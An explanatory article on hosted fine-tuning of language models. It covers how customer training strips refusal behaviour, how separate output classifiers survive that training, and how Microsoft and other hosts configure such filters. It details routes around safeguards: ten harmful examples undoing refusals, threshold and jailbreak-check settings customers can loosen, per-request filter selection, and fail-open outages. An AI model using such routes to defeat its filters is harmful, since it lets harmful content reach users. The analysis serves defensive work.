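# Safety Classifiers Kept Separate from Fine-Tuned Models in Hosted AI Services

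## Hosted fine-tuning and how it weakens a model's refusals

In hosted fine-tuning, a customer supplies training data, and a provider trains a language model on it and serves the result over the internet. The model before this training is called the base model, and the model after it is called the tuned model. Companies buy the service to get a particular style of answer, or to make a small, cheap model do one job about as well as a large one.

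Most of these base models have gone through refusal training, which teaches them to decline harmful requests, such as a request for working malware. This training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A customer's fine-tuning also changes how the model responds, so it can weaken or remove the refusals. Providers therefore often add a separate classifier that checks the tuned model's inputs or outputs. The customer's training cannot change this classifier's weights.

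### What the customer does and what the provider keeps

Fine-tuning a hosted model takes little work from the customer. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the steps. The customer writes a file of example conversations, each with a prompt and the answer the model should give, then uploads the file, picks a base model and starts a job. The file needs at least ten examples, and OpenAI suggests starting with 50. Minutes or hours later, the customer receives the fine-tuned model's name and uses it in requests in place of the base model's name.

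Companies fine-tune models mostly to save money and time. Microsoft says Docusign, which handles electronic documents, used tuned models to cut its cost per document by more than half and double its processing speed. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but it is plausible because a tuned model needs fewer instructions in every request, and a smaller model may be enough.

Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which avoids the expense of retraining every weight for every customer. LoRA leaves the base weights fixed and trains an adapter, a small set of added weights that stores what the model learns from the customer's data. For example, a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA might train two thin matrices to adjust it, B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and A with 16 rows and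 4,096 columns. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as W. The tuned model then computes with W + BA.

Fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter can remove a model's refusals even though the base weights W never change. The tuned model uses the sum W + BA, and the adapter's update BA can cancel whatever in W produced a refusal.

The provider still keeps a good deal of control. The customer can send requests to the tuned model but never receives its weights, and every request runs on the provider's machines. Microsoft's documentation from March 2025 says that, before a tuned model goes into use, the company screens the training file, rejects the job if it finds harmful content, and after training runs simulated conversations with the model to look for harmful answers. Once the model is in service, the provider can filter its traffic or switch it off.

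### Who offers the service in late 2026

OpenAI opened self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, and later reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models with it. OpenAI is now closing the service in stages. On 7 May 2026 it closed the service to organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on 2 July to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027.

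Tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini all shut down on 14 January 2027, along with their tuned versions. A customer who tunes GPT-4.1 in the first days of that month will be able to use the result for less than two weeks, unless OpenAI agrees to sell dedicated capacity beyond the shutdown date. An August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for tuned versions of several other models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano.

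Microsoft is continuing to offer fine-tuning, partly on the same models. In May 2026 it listed six OpenAI models as generally available for tuning on Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, with GPT-5 in private preview. It also listed four open-weight models (models whose developers publish the weights): Ministral-3B, Qwen-32B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b. Under Microsoft's retirement schedule as of June, new customers could tune the six OpenAI models only until the base models retired in October 2026. Existing customers can keep training until April 2027 at the earliest, and their tuned models run until October 2027. A tuned GPT-4.1 can therefore run nine months longer at Microsoft than at OpenAI. On 24 November, *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) still listed training among the platform's areas of new work.

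Microsoft also said in November 2026 that it would license the weights of its own models to customers who want to tune them, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing*. If the licence lets customers run the weights on their own machines, this is no longer hosted fine-tuning, and Microsoft would have no traffic to filter.

Google and Amazon sold hosted fine-tuning in 2025 through their cloud platforms, Vertex AI and Bedrock, though their terms may have changed since. Specialist hosts of open-weight models are also in the market. One of them, Baseten, advertises both training and serving, but its November 2026 partnership with Microsoft covers only serving. OpenAI's exit and Microsoft's list of open-weight models suggest that the company responsible for the filter will more often be a cloud host than the developer of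 the base model.

### Why refusals are easy to lose

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model until the customer's example answers become more probable. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the goal as choosing the change in weights Δθ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Here θ is the base model's weights and m is the number of examples. In each example, s is the system prompt (a standing instruction to the model), u is the user's message and a is the answer the customer wants. The sum has no term for refusals, so if a change in the weights makes the customer's answers more probable but refusals rarer, the training does not penalize the loss of refusals.

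Qi and colleagues tested how much this matters. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, on their own equipment. They sent each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories drawn from the two companies' usage policies. GPT-4 graded the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that got a 5.

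Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass through Alpaca, a widely used set of harmless instructions and answers, raised its harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. Dolly, another harmless set, raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. Llama-2's rate started lower and rose to 16.1% with Alpaca and 12.1% with Dolly. After fine-tuning, the models were consistently more vulnerable on malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than on the other categories.

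Those models are now outdated, but the effect has also appeared in later ones. *RefusalGuard* (2026) tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B with ordinary LoRA on GSM8K, a harmless dataset of school maths word problems. Both models lost a substantial part of their safety, though less than after training on harmful data. They are small open-weight models from 2024, so the result is only indirect evidence about large commercial models.

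The largest recent figure comes from *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), which studied three models that take sound as input. Fine-tuning on harmless audio raised the rate of harmful compliance from single digits to as much as 87.12%. However, the researchers had deliberately selected the audio, and *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the choice of harmless examples affects how much safety a model loses. A customer who collects data for ordinary reasons should expect a smaller loss, but has no easy way to know how much smaller.

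Researchers disagree about why harmless fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model forgets its earlier training, or that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) lists several later proposals: a few unusual training examples cause most of the weakening, the training settings are too aggressive, or refusals are fragile because of the shape of the loss landscape (how the model's error varies with its weights). It proposes instead that refusal depends on a routing mechanism towards the model's output side, and that harmless tuning disrupts this mechanism.

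The audio study fits the routing account fairly well, because tuning suppressed refusal in those models but left their internal detection of harmful requests in place. It doesn't rule out the other proposals. Some of them concern what in the training weakens refusals rather than which part of the model the training changes, so they and the routing account could both be right.

### Losing refusals by accident and removing them on purpose

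A customer who fine-tunes a model on maths problems or support tickets does not want it to stop refusing harmful requests, and may never test whether it still refuses them. Qi and colleagues describe a hypothetical chatbot for high school students. Its operator trusts the base model's safety, but fine-tuning weakens it without the operator noticing, and the chatbot gives a student harmful content unrelated to its purpose. In such cases, the harmful request comes from one of the customer's users, and nobody has trained the model to hide its answer.

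A customer who wants to remove a model's refusals can do far more damage with far less data. Fine-tuning on ten openly harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%, at a cost of under 20 cents, and raised Llama-2's from 0.3% to 50.0%. OpenAI's service accepted the training data. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI before they published, and it may have tightened its checks afterwards, so the GPT-3.5 figures describe the service in 2023. However, the weakness has not gone away. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) reports that deliberately removing refusals cut safety scores by more than 60% on average and also worked on closed commercial models.

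A customer who deliberately weakens a model's refusals writes the training data and later sends the harmful requests, so they can prepare one with the other in mind. A filter that copes well with accidental failures may do much worse against such a customer.

Providers can try to protect refusals during training, which helps up to a point. Qi and colleagues mixed examples of proper refusals into the training data. Adding 100 of these to 100 harmful examples cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. Adding 500 to the Alpaca dataset cut the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 didn't lower it further. All these rates were still well above the base model's. *RefusalGuard* proposes a training method that protects the internal structure behind refusals, and reports that it preserves safety much better than plain LoRA while keeping competitive maths scores.

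Checks before deployment also have gaps. Screening the training file can't prevent accidental loss of refusals, because harmless data contains nothing to flag, and Qi and colleagues showed that some deliberately damaging data passes too. Testing the finished model is a sensible precaution against accidents, but it is weaker against a determined customer. One of their tuned models had a harmfulness rate of only 4.2% on the standard test but 63.3% under conditions the researchers had prepared in advance.

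### How to measure a filter

If neither the training nor the checks can guarantee refusals, the provider needs another way to catch harmful content while the tuned model is in use. A classifier, which is a program that sorts its input into categories, can do this by separating harmful text from harmless text. It usually gives each text a score, often between 0 and 1, with higher scores for texts that look more harmful. The provider picks a threshold, and a filter acts on any text that scores above it, for example by blocking an answer.

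Two numbers describe how well this works. Recall is the share of harmful content that the filter catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless content that it wrongly flags. Suppose a filter reads 10,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful, and the provider tries it at two thresholds (the counts are invented):

| Threshold | Harmful answers flagged | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged | Harmless answers passed | Recall | False positive rate |
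|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70 | 30 | 99 | 9,801 | 70% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 495 | 9,405 | 90% | 5% |

Lowering the threshold catches 20 more harmful answers and flags 396 more harmless ones. The same classifier produced both rows, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. When harmful answers are rare, even a low false positive rate can mean that most flags are wrong. At the higher threshold, the filter flags only 1% of harmless answers, but these make up 99 of its 169 flags.

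Qi and colleagues ran moderation tools over the 100 harmful requests and 100 harmful answers from their own training data. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 17 of the requests and 21 of the answers. At a threshold of 0.7, Perspective, a Google tool that scores text for toxicity, flagged 4 and 17, and Detoxify, an open-source equivalent, flagged 6 and 27. The researchers' own GPT-4 grader, a far larger model, flagged all 100 examples. Because every example was harmful, these results measure recall but not the false positive rate, and a filter that flagged everything would have matched the GPT-4 grader.

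## Why a filter outside the tuned model survives tuning

Because a customer's training leaves a separate filter's weights alone, the filter's rule for blocking answers stays the same. As *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) describes that rule, the filter blocks an answer y if its risk score S(y) is above the threshold τ:

$$S(y) > \tau$$

The tuned model's weights affect which answer it writes, but under this rule the filter's decision depends only on the answer's text. If the base model and the tuned model write the same malware instructions, the filter blocks both or neither, however the customer trained the model. The same is true of filters that also read the user's request, as long as both models received the same request.

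This protection holds only if the filter is separate from the tuned model. In *Beyond Training*, a review of ways to control AI systems while they run, Ansari (2026) counts several designs as output filtering. In one, the served model checks its own answers, so fine-tuning can spoil the check by changing the model that performs it. Customers cannot change a separate moderation classifier unless they also control the platform. An activation probe is only partly separate, because it reads the tuned model's internal activations, which tuning can change.

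Ansari still rates output filtering as inadequate against fine-tuners of medium or high capability. This is because Ansari uses a cautious scoring rule, rating output filtering as a whole and giving no credit for external parts that survive fine-tuning. Ansari says a reader who credited those parts would rate some of these cases higher. That seems right for a hosted service, where the provider runs the filter.

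However, a filter that customers can't alter can still meet answers that it handles badly. Its recall is an average over the harmful answers that a particular model writes:

$$r(\theta) = \Pr\left[\,S(y) > \tau \mid y \text{ is a harmful answer from the model with weights } \theta\,\right]$$

Tuning changes θ but not S or τ, so it changes which answers go into the average. A filter might catch nearly all harmful answers in plain English but far fewer in a style that was rare in its training data. A customer could shift a model's answers into such a style by accident, for example by training it to write clipped clinical notes, or on purpose, by training it to disguise the content of its answers.

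### How many harmful answers get through

The number of harmful answers that reach users depends on both the model and the filter:

$$\text{harmful answers delivered} = \text{harmful requests} \times \text{share the model answers} \times (1 - \text{recall})$$

Here is the formula worked through for 10,000 harmful requests, with invented numbers:

| Case | Share answered | Recall | Harmful answers written | Harmful answers delivered |
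|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 95% | 200 | 10 |
| Tuned model, same recall | 80% | 95% | 8,000 | 400 |
| Tuned model, lower recall | 80% | 40% | 8,000 | 4,800 |

In the second row, the filter works as well as before and blocks 7,600 answers. The system still leaks 40 times as many harmful answers, because tuning has removed the refusals that used to stop most requests. The base model with no filter would have delivered 200 harmful answers, half as many as the tuned model delivers with one. The filter would need a recall of 99.875% to bring the leak back down to 10. If tuning also cuts recall to 40%, as in the third row, the leak grows by another factor of 12.

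The 40-fold increase may be too high an estimate when tuning removes refusals by accident. If a base model refuses well, the harmful requests it still answers are mostly deceptively worded, and the answers to these may be hard for the filter to catch too. Once tuning has removed the refusals, the model also answers blunt requests, and those answers should be easier for the filter to catch. The filter's average recall could therefore rise.

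Anthropic's experiments show how much each layer's contribution depends on the requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran a sample of prompts from a red-teaming programme on CBRN weapons through different versions of the system. They counted a prompt as successful if the response had at least half as much detail as a model with no safety training typically gave. About 16% of the prompts succeeded against the model with no safety training, and about 14% against the one with refusal training. Adding an input classifier cut the latter to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%.

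Refusal training did little here because people had written the prompts to get past the system's safeguards, but losing it could matter much more on blunt prompts. Sharma and colleagues don't report a test of the model without safety training behind both classifiers, the closest match to a tuned model that no longer refuses. If the classifiers caught the same share of successful attacks on that model, the success rate would be about 0.6%. The classifiers were also so strict that the system refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic. A later version did better on the same prompts with a false positive rate of about 1.7%, although the red-teamers had not had a chance to target it.

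### What filters catch when the model doesn't refuse

There seems to be no published measurement of exactly what a hosting provider would want to know, which is how much plainly worded harmful output from customers' tuned models a separate filter catches. The nearest comes from Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *ALIGNBEAM*. They put Llama Guard, Meta's open-weight safety classifier, behind a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had never had refusal training. The table gives the share of prompts that ended in a refusal, whether from the model or from the filter:

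| Test set | Type of prompt | No filter | Llama Guard on responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Harmful | 15.0% | 98.2% |
| AdvBench | Harmful | 17.5% | 99.4% |
| Sorry-Bench | Harmful | 10.9% | 83.4% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Harmless | 11.0% | 34.6% |
| JailbreakBench | Harmless | 10.0% | 39.0% |

Very little got through on two of the three harmful sets, which is encouraging for accidental loss of refusals. But the percentages are not quite recall, since HarmBench's own grading model classified 49.1% of the unfiltered answers as harmless, largely because many were incoherent. Llama Guard must have blocked many of those answers too, so its decisions may have depended more on the topic than on any usable harmful content. It also blocked many harmless prompts, but these came from OR-Bench-Hard, which consists of harmless prompts that look harmful. It should block a smaller share of the harmless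 prompts in ordinary traffic.

Chawla and colleagues also tested models tuned for medicine, finance and maths. Without a filter, these models refused only 13% to 23% of the HarmBench prompts. The main comparison with Llama Guard did not include them, so it is unclear whether the filter works as well on their specialist language.

Other results vary widely. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) asked models to translate harmful text and tested four external filters. With any of the filters in place, no model gave harmful responses more than 5.3% of the time under baseline conditions. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) found that running OpenAI's moderation tool on the answers improved safety scores by only 0.10 to 0.23 on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to stop a model from refusing. The second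 paper was promoting a rival method, and the two studies used different prompts, so the gap is not all due to the filters.

The most direct, though imprecise, evidence about commercial services comes from *TrojanPraise* (2026), which reports that tuned models still gave some harmful answers to explicit requests, despite whatever filters the providers were running.

### Secrets that can be listed and harm that can't

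Filters can be far more reliable when the provider knows exactly what to look for. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, hid three secrets in a model's system prompt, including an authentication token. An automated attacker tried to extract them, sending ten prompts per round and learning from the responses. One defence, an output filter, blocked any response containing a string from the system prompt. The filter let no secrets through in runs of 500 rounds, alone or combined with the other defences. The paper gives the total as 15,000 attacks, though its six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000. Every defence that relied on the model to follow instructions broke within 300 rounds.

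The count of zero leaks is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the experiment detected leaks by matching strings, as the filter did. If the model had reworded or encoded a secret, both the filter and the scoring could have missed it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Several of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems. Still, for a secret such as a password, blocking the exact string is much of what a filter needs to do.

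The experiment also shows that independence from the served model isn't enough to make a defence hold. Another defence screened users' prompts before they reached the model, using fixed patterns and a separate call to a language model as a classifier. Like the output filter, it was independent of the served model, yet it broke after 39 rounds, sooner than any other defence in the long runs. Deep and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the task. The output filter only had to check for a short list of strings, whereas the input screen had to anticipate every way of asking for them.

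Detecting hazardous knowledge is more like screening inputs. A provider can't list every passage that would help someone make a nerve agent, because the same information can be reworded, reordered or translated, so a classifier has to generalise from labelled examples. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) argues that fixed categories and finite labelled data limit what such filters can cover, especially for subtle harms and for languages other than English.

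The filter gives the same text the same decision until the provider updates it. Customers can't train it to let a harmful passage through, but it will also keep missing any harmful passage it has missed before.

### Making refusals harder to remove

An alternative to a separate filter is to train the model so that its refusals survive later fine-tuning. Many researchers have tried this, with poor results so far against determined attackers. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five with such protection built in. They searched for the most damaging settings of nine attacks, and counted only attacks that left the model with at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Every model could be pushed above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, which rated how willing, specific and convincing the answers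 were.

One protected model, trained with a method called TAR, had a worst-case score 0.12 lower than its unprotected counterpart. But even before any attack, it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, versus about 45% for the unprotected model. Some of the drop came from not following the required answer format, but most came from wrong answers.

These tests assume that the attacker has the weights, which customers of a hosted service don't have. Hossain and colleagues also tried a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. With well-chosen settings, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) finds that such defences erode when the attacker trains for longer, which anyone with the weights can do. A hosting provider can limit the length of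 training, so a defence that fails for open-weight models might still be worth using in a hosted service.

Providers can also intervene during the customer's training. *GradShield* (2026) estimates how much each training example would damage the model's safety, and removes the worst ones. If training on example i would change the weights by Δθᵢ, and J(θ) is a measure of the model's safety on a set of test prompts, the effect is roughly

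$$\Delta J \approx \nabla J(\theta) \cdot \Delta\theta_i$$

A strongly negative value means training on the example would make the model less safe. Checking this value can catch innocent-looking examples that ordinary screening of training files lets through. Safety examples to mix into the customer's data, as Qi and colleagues did, can be quick to produce. *GR-SAP* (2026) generated a set for each model in about 13 minutes on a single high-end graphics processor, and the set can be reused across training jobs.

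The method that Chawla and colleagues propose restores refusals after tuning instead. For the first few tokens (pieces of words) of each answer, it blends the tuned model's predictions with those of a small model that still refuses:

$$p = \alpha\, p_{\text{safe}} + (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{tuned}}$$

The customer's training doesn't change the small model's weights, just as it doesn't change a filter's. With α at 0.5, refusals on AdvBench rose from 38.1% to 91.5% on average across five models. On WildJailbreak, which contains more elaborate harmful requests, they rose by only 1.5 percentage points. The default version also had roughly fivefold computing overhead, which is a lot for a method that mainly helps with easier cases.

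Providers have good reason to use both refusals and filters, because each reduces a different term in the formula. Suppose better training held the share of harmful requests answered to 20% instead of 80%. In the third row of the invented example, harmful answers delivered would fall from 4,800 to 1,200, even with the filter still catching only 40%. Refusals also cover topics that a filter wasn't built for. A filter for CBRN content doesn't block fraud, so a model that has lost its refusals has no protection against fraud requests unless the provider runs another filter.

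Filters matter most when a customer has deliberately removed a model's refusals, or when the model never had strong ones. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a model tuned for cybersecurity, with only basic safety training and no output filter. Its developers recommend deploying it with Llama Guard.

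## How hosting services attach filters to customers' models

After tuning a model on Microsoft's Foundry, a customer creates a deployment, which gives the model an address that applications can send requests to. Microsoft attaches its filter to this deployment. Microsoft's setup template lists the model and the filter as separate settings, so a customer can change one without changing the other. The customer's training therefore can't alter the filter, but the customer still controls many of the filter's settings.

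### One request through Microsoft's service

Suppose an insurer has tuned GPT-4.1 mini to draft letters about claims. When an employee asks for a letter, the insurer's application sends the conversation to the deployment, and Microsoft runs an input filter first. In a chat, Microsoft checks only the latest user message for the four main kinds of harm. By default it also looks for jailbreak attempts. If the message reaches the threshold, the application gets an HTTP 400 error with the code "content_filter", and the model never receives the request.

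If the message passes, the tuned model writes its answer and Microsoft's classifiers check that too. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the application gets HTTP 200, the normal code for success, even if the filter blocks the answer. A field called finish_reason shows why the text ended, with "stop" for an ordinary answer, "length" for one that hit its maximum length, and "content_filter" for a blocked one. A blocked answer usually contains no text, though part of a long answer occasionally comes through. If the application streams the answer, text arrives in segments until the filter detects something.

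An application can also request several alternative answers in one call. The filter checks each separately, so the insurer might get two letters and one blocked answer. Microsoft can return annotations that give the severity of the text in each category, even when the filter doesn't block it.

### What the default filter looks for

Microsoft's main classifiers sort each text into one of four severity levels (safe, low, medium or high) in each of four categories. The threshold is therefore a level, not a number between 0 and 1. By default, the filter blocks prompts and answers at medium severity or above. The table summarises Microsoft's definitions:

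| Category | What it covers | Examples at medium severity |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and fairness | Attacks on people for their race, religion, gender, disability and similar traits | Dehumanising insults, denial of the Holocaust |
| Sexual | Sexual content, including abuse and exploitation | Explicit descriptions of arousal |
| Violence | Physical harm, weapons, terrorism, stalking | Instructions for violence that could harm one person or many |
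| Self-harm | Suicide, self-injury, eating disorders | Advice on how to self-harm |

Microsoft's filters have no category for weapons-related science. The violence category may still catch some of it, because instructions for an attack that could cause mass harm count as medium severity. A laboratory procedure that never mentions hurting anyone might pass, because Microsoft classes violence-related terms as safe in contexts such as science, medicine and education. The classifier may be stricter or looser than these written definitions, so they don't show exactly what it will block.

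The default filter also has no category for malware, economic harm, fraud or political campaigning. Qi and colleagues' fine-tuned models were most vulnerable on these topics. If that pattern from 2023 still holds, the filter offers the least protection on the topics where fine-tuning most weakens a model's safety.

Microsoft also runs classifiers that detect jailbreak attempts, known copyrighted text, and code from public repositories. Customers can add blocklists of specific terms, which work better for a secret project name than for a whole field of chemistry.

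### What customers can change

According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, any customer can set the threshold in each category to low, medium or high, with different settings for prompts and answers. The low setting blocks all content of low severity or above, while the high setting blocks only high-severity content. A customer can therefore raise the violence threshold from medium to high without approval, which lets through instructions for violence that Microsoft grades as medium severity. Any customer can also switch off the jailbreak check.

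For OpenAI's models, customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the filter off for a harm category or to have it only annotate the text. Only "managed customers" can apply, and in December 2025 Microsoft wasn't accepting new ones. Under the June 2026 instructions, customers can override the controls for the four harms, but only approved managed customers can delete them.

Customers can also weaken the filter by mistake. In June 2026, Microsoft labelled the low setting "least restrictive" and the high setting "most restrictive", but by its own definitions the low setting flags the most content and the high setting the least. A cautious customer who trusted the labels would choose the high setting, which is the weakest filter that doesn't require approval.

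A request can specify another filter that the customer has already created, and Microsoft then applies that filter to the request instead of the deployment's. Creating a filter requires an account owner's role, but Microsoft's sample request for selecting one uses only an ordinary access key. A company that keeps a lenient filter for testing may therefore be making it available to every application with a key.

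Microsoft's customers can also assign a filter to an agent, a program in which a model can use tools such as a search engine or a database. Microsoft then applies the agent's filter in place of the underlying model's, even if the model's was stricter. In Microsoft's example, the agent's filter has no violence control for tool calls, so nothing scans them for violence. Agent filters were still in preview in June 2026.

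There are good reasons to give customers some control over filters. For example, a publisher of crime novels needs more tolerance for violence than a homework helper does. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, describes an organisation that needed violent examples in its training data to tune a model as a classifier. It had permission to modify its filters, but the training job still failed because customers cannot change the thresholds in Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which cover the training data and the finished model.

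Letting customers adjust the filter does little harm when they have weakened a model's refusals by accident, because they have no particular reason to loosen the filter and may want to tighten it. If a customer removes refusals on purpose, Microsoft can rely only on the protections that the customer can't change. For customers without special approval, the main one is the blocking of high-severity content in four categories. Microsoft also monitors the service separately for content and behaviour that suggest a breach of its terms, which may catch a customer after the fact.

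### Whether tuned models get the same defaults

Tuned versions of OpenAI's models probably get the same default filter as their base models. Microsoft says the default configuration applies to all Foundry models except audio models such as Whisper. Its sample request for deploying a tuned GPT-4.1 mini doesn't specify a filter, and deployments without a custom filter normally get the default one. But Microsoft doesn't mention tuned models separately when it describes the defaults, so this conclusion is an inference from the general rule.

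Applying the same default filter to a tuned model doesn't guarantee the same protection, because tuning changes the answers the filter screens. Changing the base model has a similar effect. Microsoft warns that GPT-5.4 is more likely than earlier versions to produce explicit content and to include harmful content in summaries. It recommends that customers review their filter settings before launch and monitor the model afterwards. Customers who tune a model have at least as much reason to do this, but they get no equivalent warning about how their particular model has changed.

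The rules are looser for some open-weight models. Microsoft lets customers deploy tuned models, both proprietary and open-source, through "serverless" endpoints, where they pay for use instead of reserving machines. According to Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, the filter is on by default for text models on these endpoints, again at medium severity. Customers can switch it off for any endpoint, and Microsoft doesn't mention needing approval. The built-in filter also works only through the Model Inference API, so customers who use another programming interface have to add filtering themselves.

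These instructions are for the older version of the Foundry portal. In the newer documentation, customers need approval to turn off filters on models that Microsoft sells directly, so the older option to turn filters off may not be available everywhere. If it is available for tuned open-weight models, a customer could remove a model's refusals and then turn off the filter without approval.

### What happens when the filter fails

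According to Microsoft's overview, if the filtering system is down or can't finish in time, the request still completes without filtering. The application gets HTTP 200 and an ordinary finish_reason, just as it would for an answer that had passed the filter. The only sign is an error in the content_filter_results field with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft recommends that developers check for this error.

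Engineers say a service fails open when it delivers answers its filter couldn't check, and fails closed when it blocks them. If a service fails closed, a fault in the filter causes an outage for every application that depends on it, including the many that never produce anything harmful. If the filter were unavailable 0.1% of the time, customers would lose about 43 minutes of service a month.

The cost of failing open depends on how good the filter is. If failures strike harmful answers at random, and the filter checks a share *a* of them with recall *r*, then

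$$\text{effective recall} = a \times r$$

The tuned model in the earlier invented example writes 8,000 harmful answers. A filter with 95% recall misses 400 of them. If the filter also fails to run on 0.1% of answers, about eight more get through, an increase of only 2%. A filter with 99.9% recall misses just eight, so the same failure rate doubles the total to about 16. A provider that spends heavily on an excellent filter could therefore lose much of the benefit through failures that would hardly matter with an ordinary one.

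A longer outage is worse than random failures, because the filter catches nothing and the customer can see from the error message that it isn't running. A customer looking for harmful answers could then send more requests until the outage ends. A base model would still refuse most plainly harmful requests, but a tuned model that has lost its refusals would not. Failing open is therefore easier to defend for base models than for tuned ones. A provider could treat the two differently, or retry the check before releasing an answer. Microsoft's overview doesn't give a failure rate, so it is hard to judge how much this matters in practice.

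Some products let the customer choose what happens when a check fails. TrueFoundry sells a gateway, software that sits between a company's applications and the models they use. Its moderation settings include "enforce", which is the default, and "enforce_but_ignore_on_error". Judging by their names, the first stops traffic when a check fails and the second lets it through. The insurer could protect its users in much the same way on Microsoft's service by making its application discard any answer that comes with the filter error, but a customer who wanted unfiltered answers would not do this.

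### How other services compare

Ansari compares filter designs at four providers, using their documentation from 22 May 2026, though with less detail on Amazon. Each provider has made a different choice:

- Amazon sells Bedrock Guardrails, a paid layer that customers configure by harm category and threshold.
- Google's Vertex AI has adjustable filters for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and "dangerous content", with five threshold values. It also has filters for child sexual abuse material and personal information that customers can't adjust.
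- OpenAI offers a free Moderation API, which customers can call before or after they call the model.
- Anthropic enforces its usage policy on its own servers, and notifies the application when it stops an answer. It can also slow, suspend or end a customer's access.

By default, Microsoft runs its own classifiers on every request to the OpenAI models it hosts, whereas a customer has to choose to call OpenAI's Moderation API. The same tuned GPT-4.1 could therefore have quite different protection at the two companies. Ansari leaves out Microsoft's version, reasoning that it is OpenAI's service with added business controls and that the findings would largely overlap, but this reasoning doesn't work well for filters.

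An old, undated post on OpenAI's forum, *Usage policy violations with fine-tuned model*, describes a model that occasionally produced violent or discriminatory text even though the customer had screened its training data with the moderation tool. The customer therefore chose to run every answer through the tool before showing it to users, but worried that the blocked answers might still put their account at risk. That worry was reasonable, since OpenAI has its own monitoring. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days unless a customer has approval for different terms.

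IBM, which hosts models on its watsonx.ai platform, turns on filters automatically for natural-language models. Prompt Lab, its tool for trying out prompts, doesn't pass flagged input to the model, and it replaces flagged output with a notice that potentially harmful text was removed. The filters work only in English and don't cover models for programming languages. IBM describes this behaviour for foundation models, so it's unclear whether tuned versions also get the filters automatically.

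The table lists what a customer with a tuned model would want to know. Several entries are unclear because Ansari doesn't record the default settings of Amazon's and Google's adjustable filters, or whether these filters cover tuned models.

| Service | On by default? | Can the customer switch it off? | Does it cover tuned models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, OpenAI models | Yes | Only with approval | Probably |
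| Microsoft, serverless endpoints (older portal) | Yes, through one interface | Yes | Probably |
| OpenAI, Moderation API | No, the customer calls it | The customer can leave it out | Yes, if the customer sends it the text |
| Google Vertex AI, adjustable filters | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Google Vertex AI, fixed filters | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
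| IBM watsonx.ai | Yes, for natural-language models | Unclear | Unclear |

Ansari rates output filtering as "currently deployable", meaning that at least one major provider already sells the necessary technology. For this rating, Ansari assumes that the deployer (the party that puts the model into service) is cooperative and that the user may be hostile. That assumption fits the insurer, which has good reason to keep the filter on while its employees or customers send the requests. But in hosted fine-tuning, the same customer can train the model, deploy it, choose the filter settings and send harmful requests.

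Ansari points out that an attacker can also choose the host with the weakest design, and that a regulator could require all hosts to match the strongest. Without such a requirement, a host that removes the off switch for its filter may lose some hostile customers to a host that still has one, particularly for open-weight models that several companies serve.

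## How input, output and exchange classifiers are trained and decide

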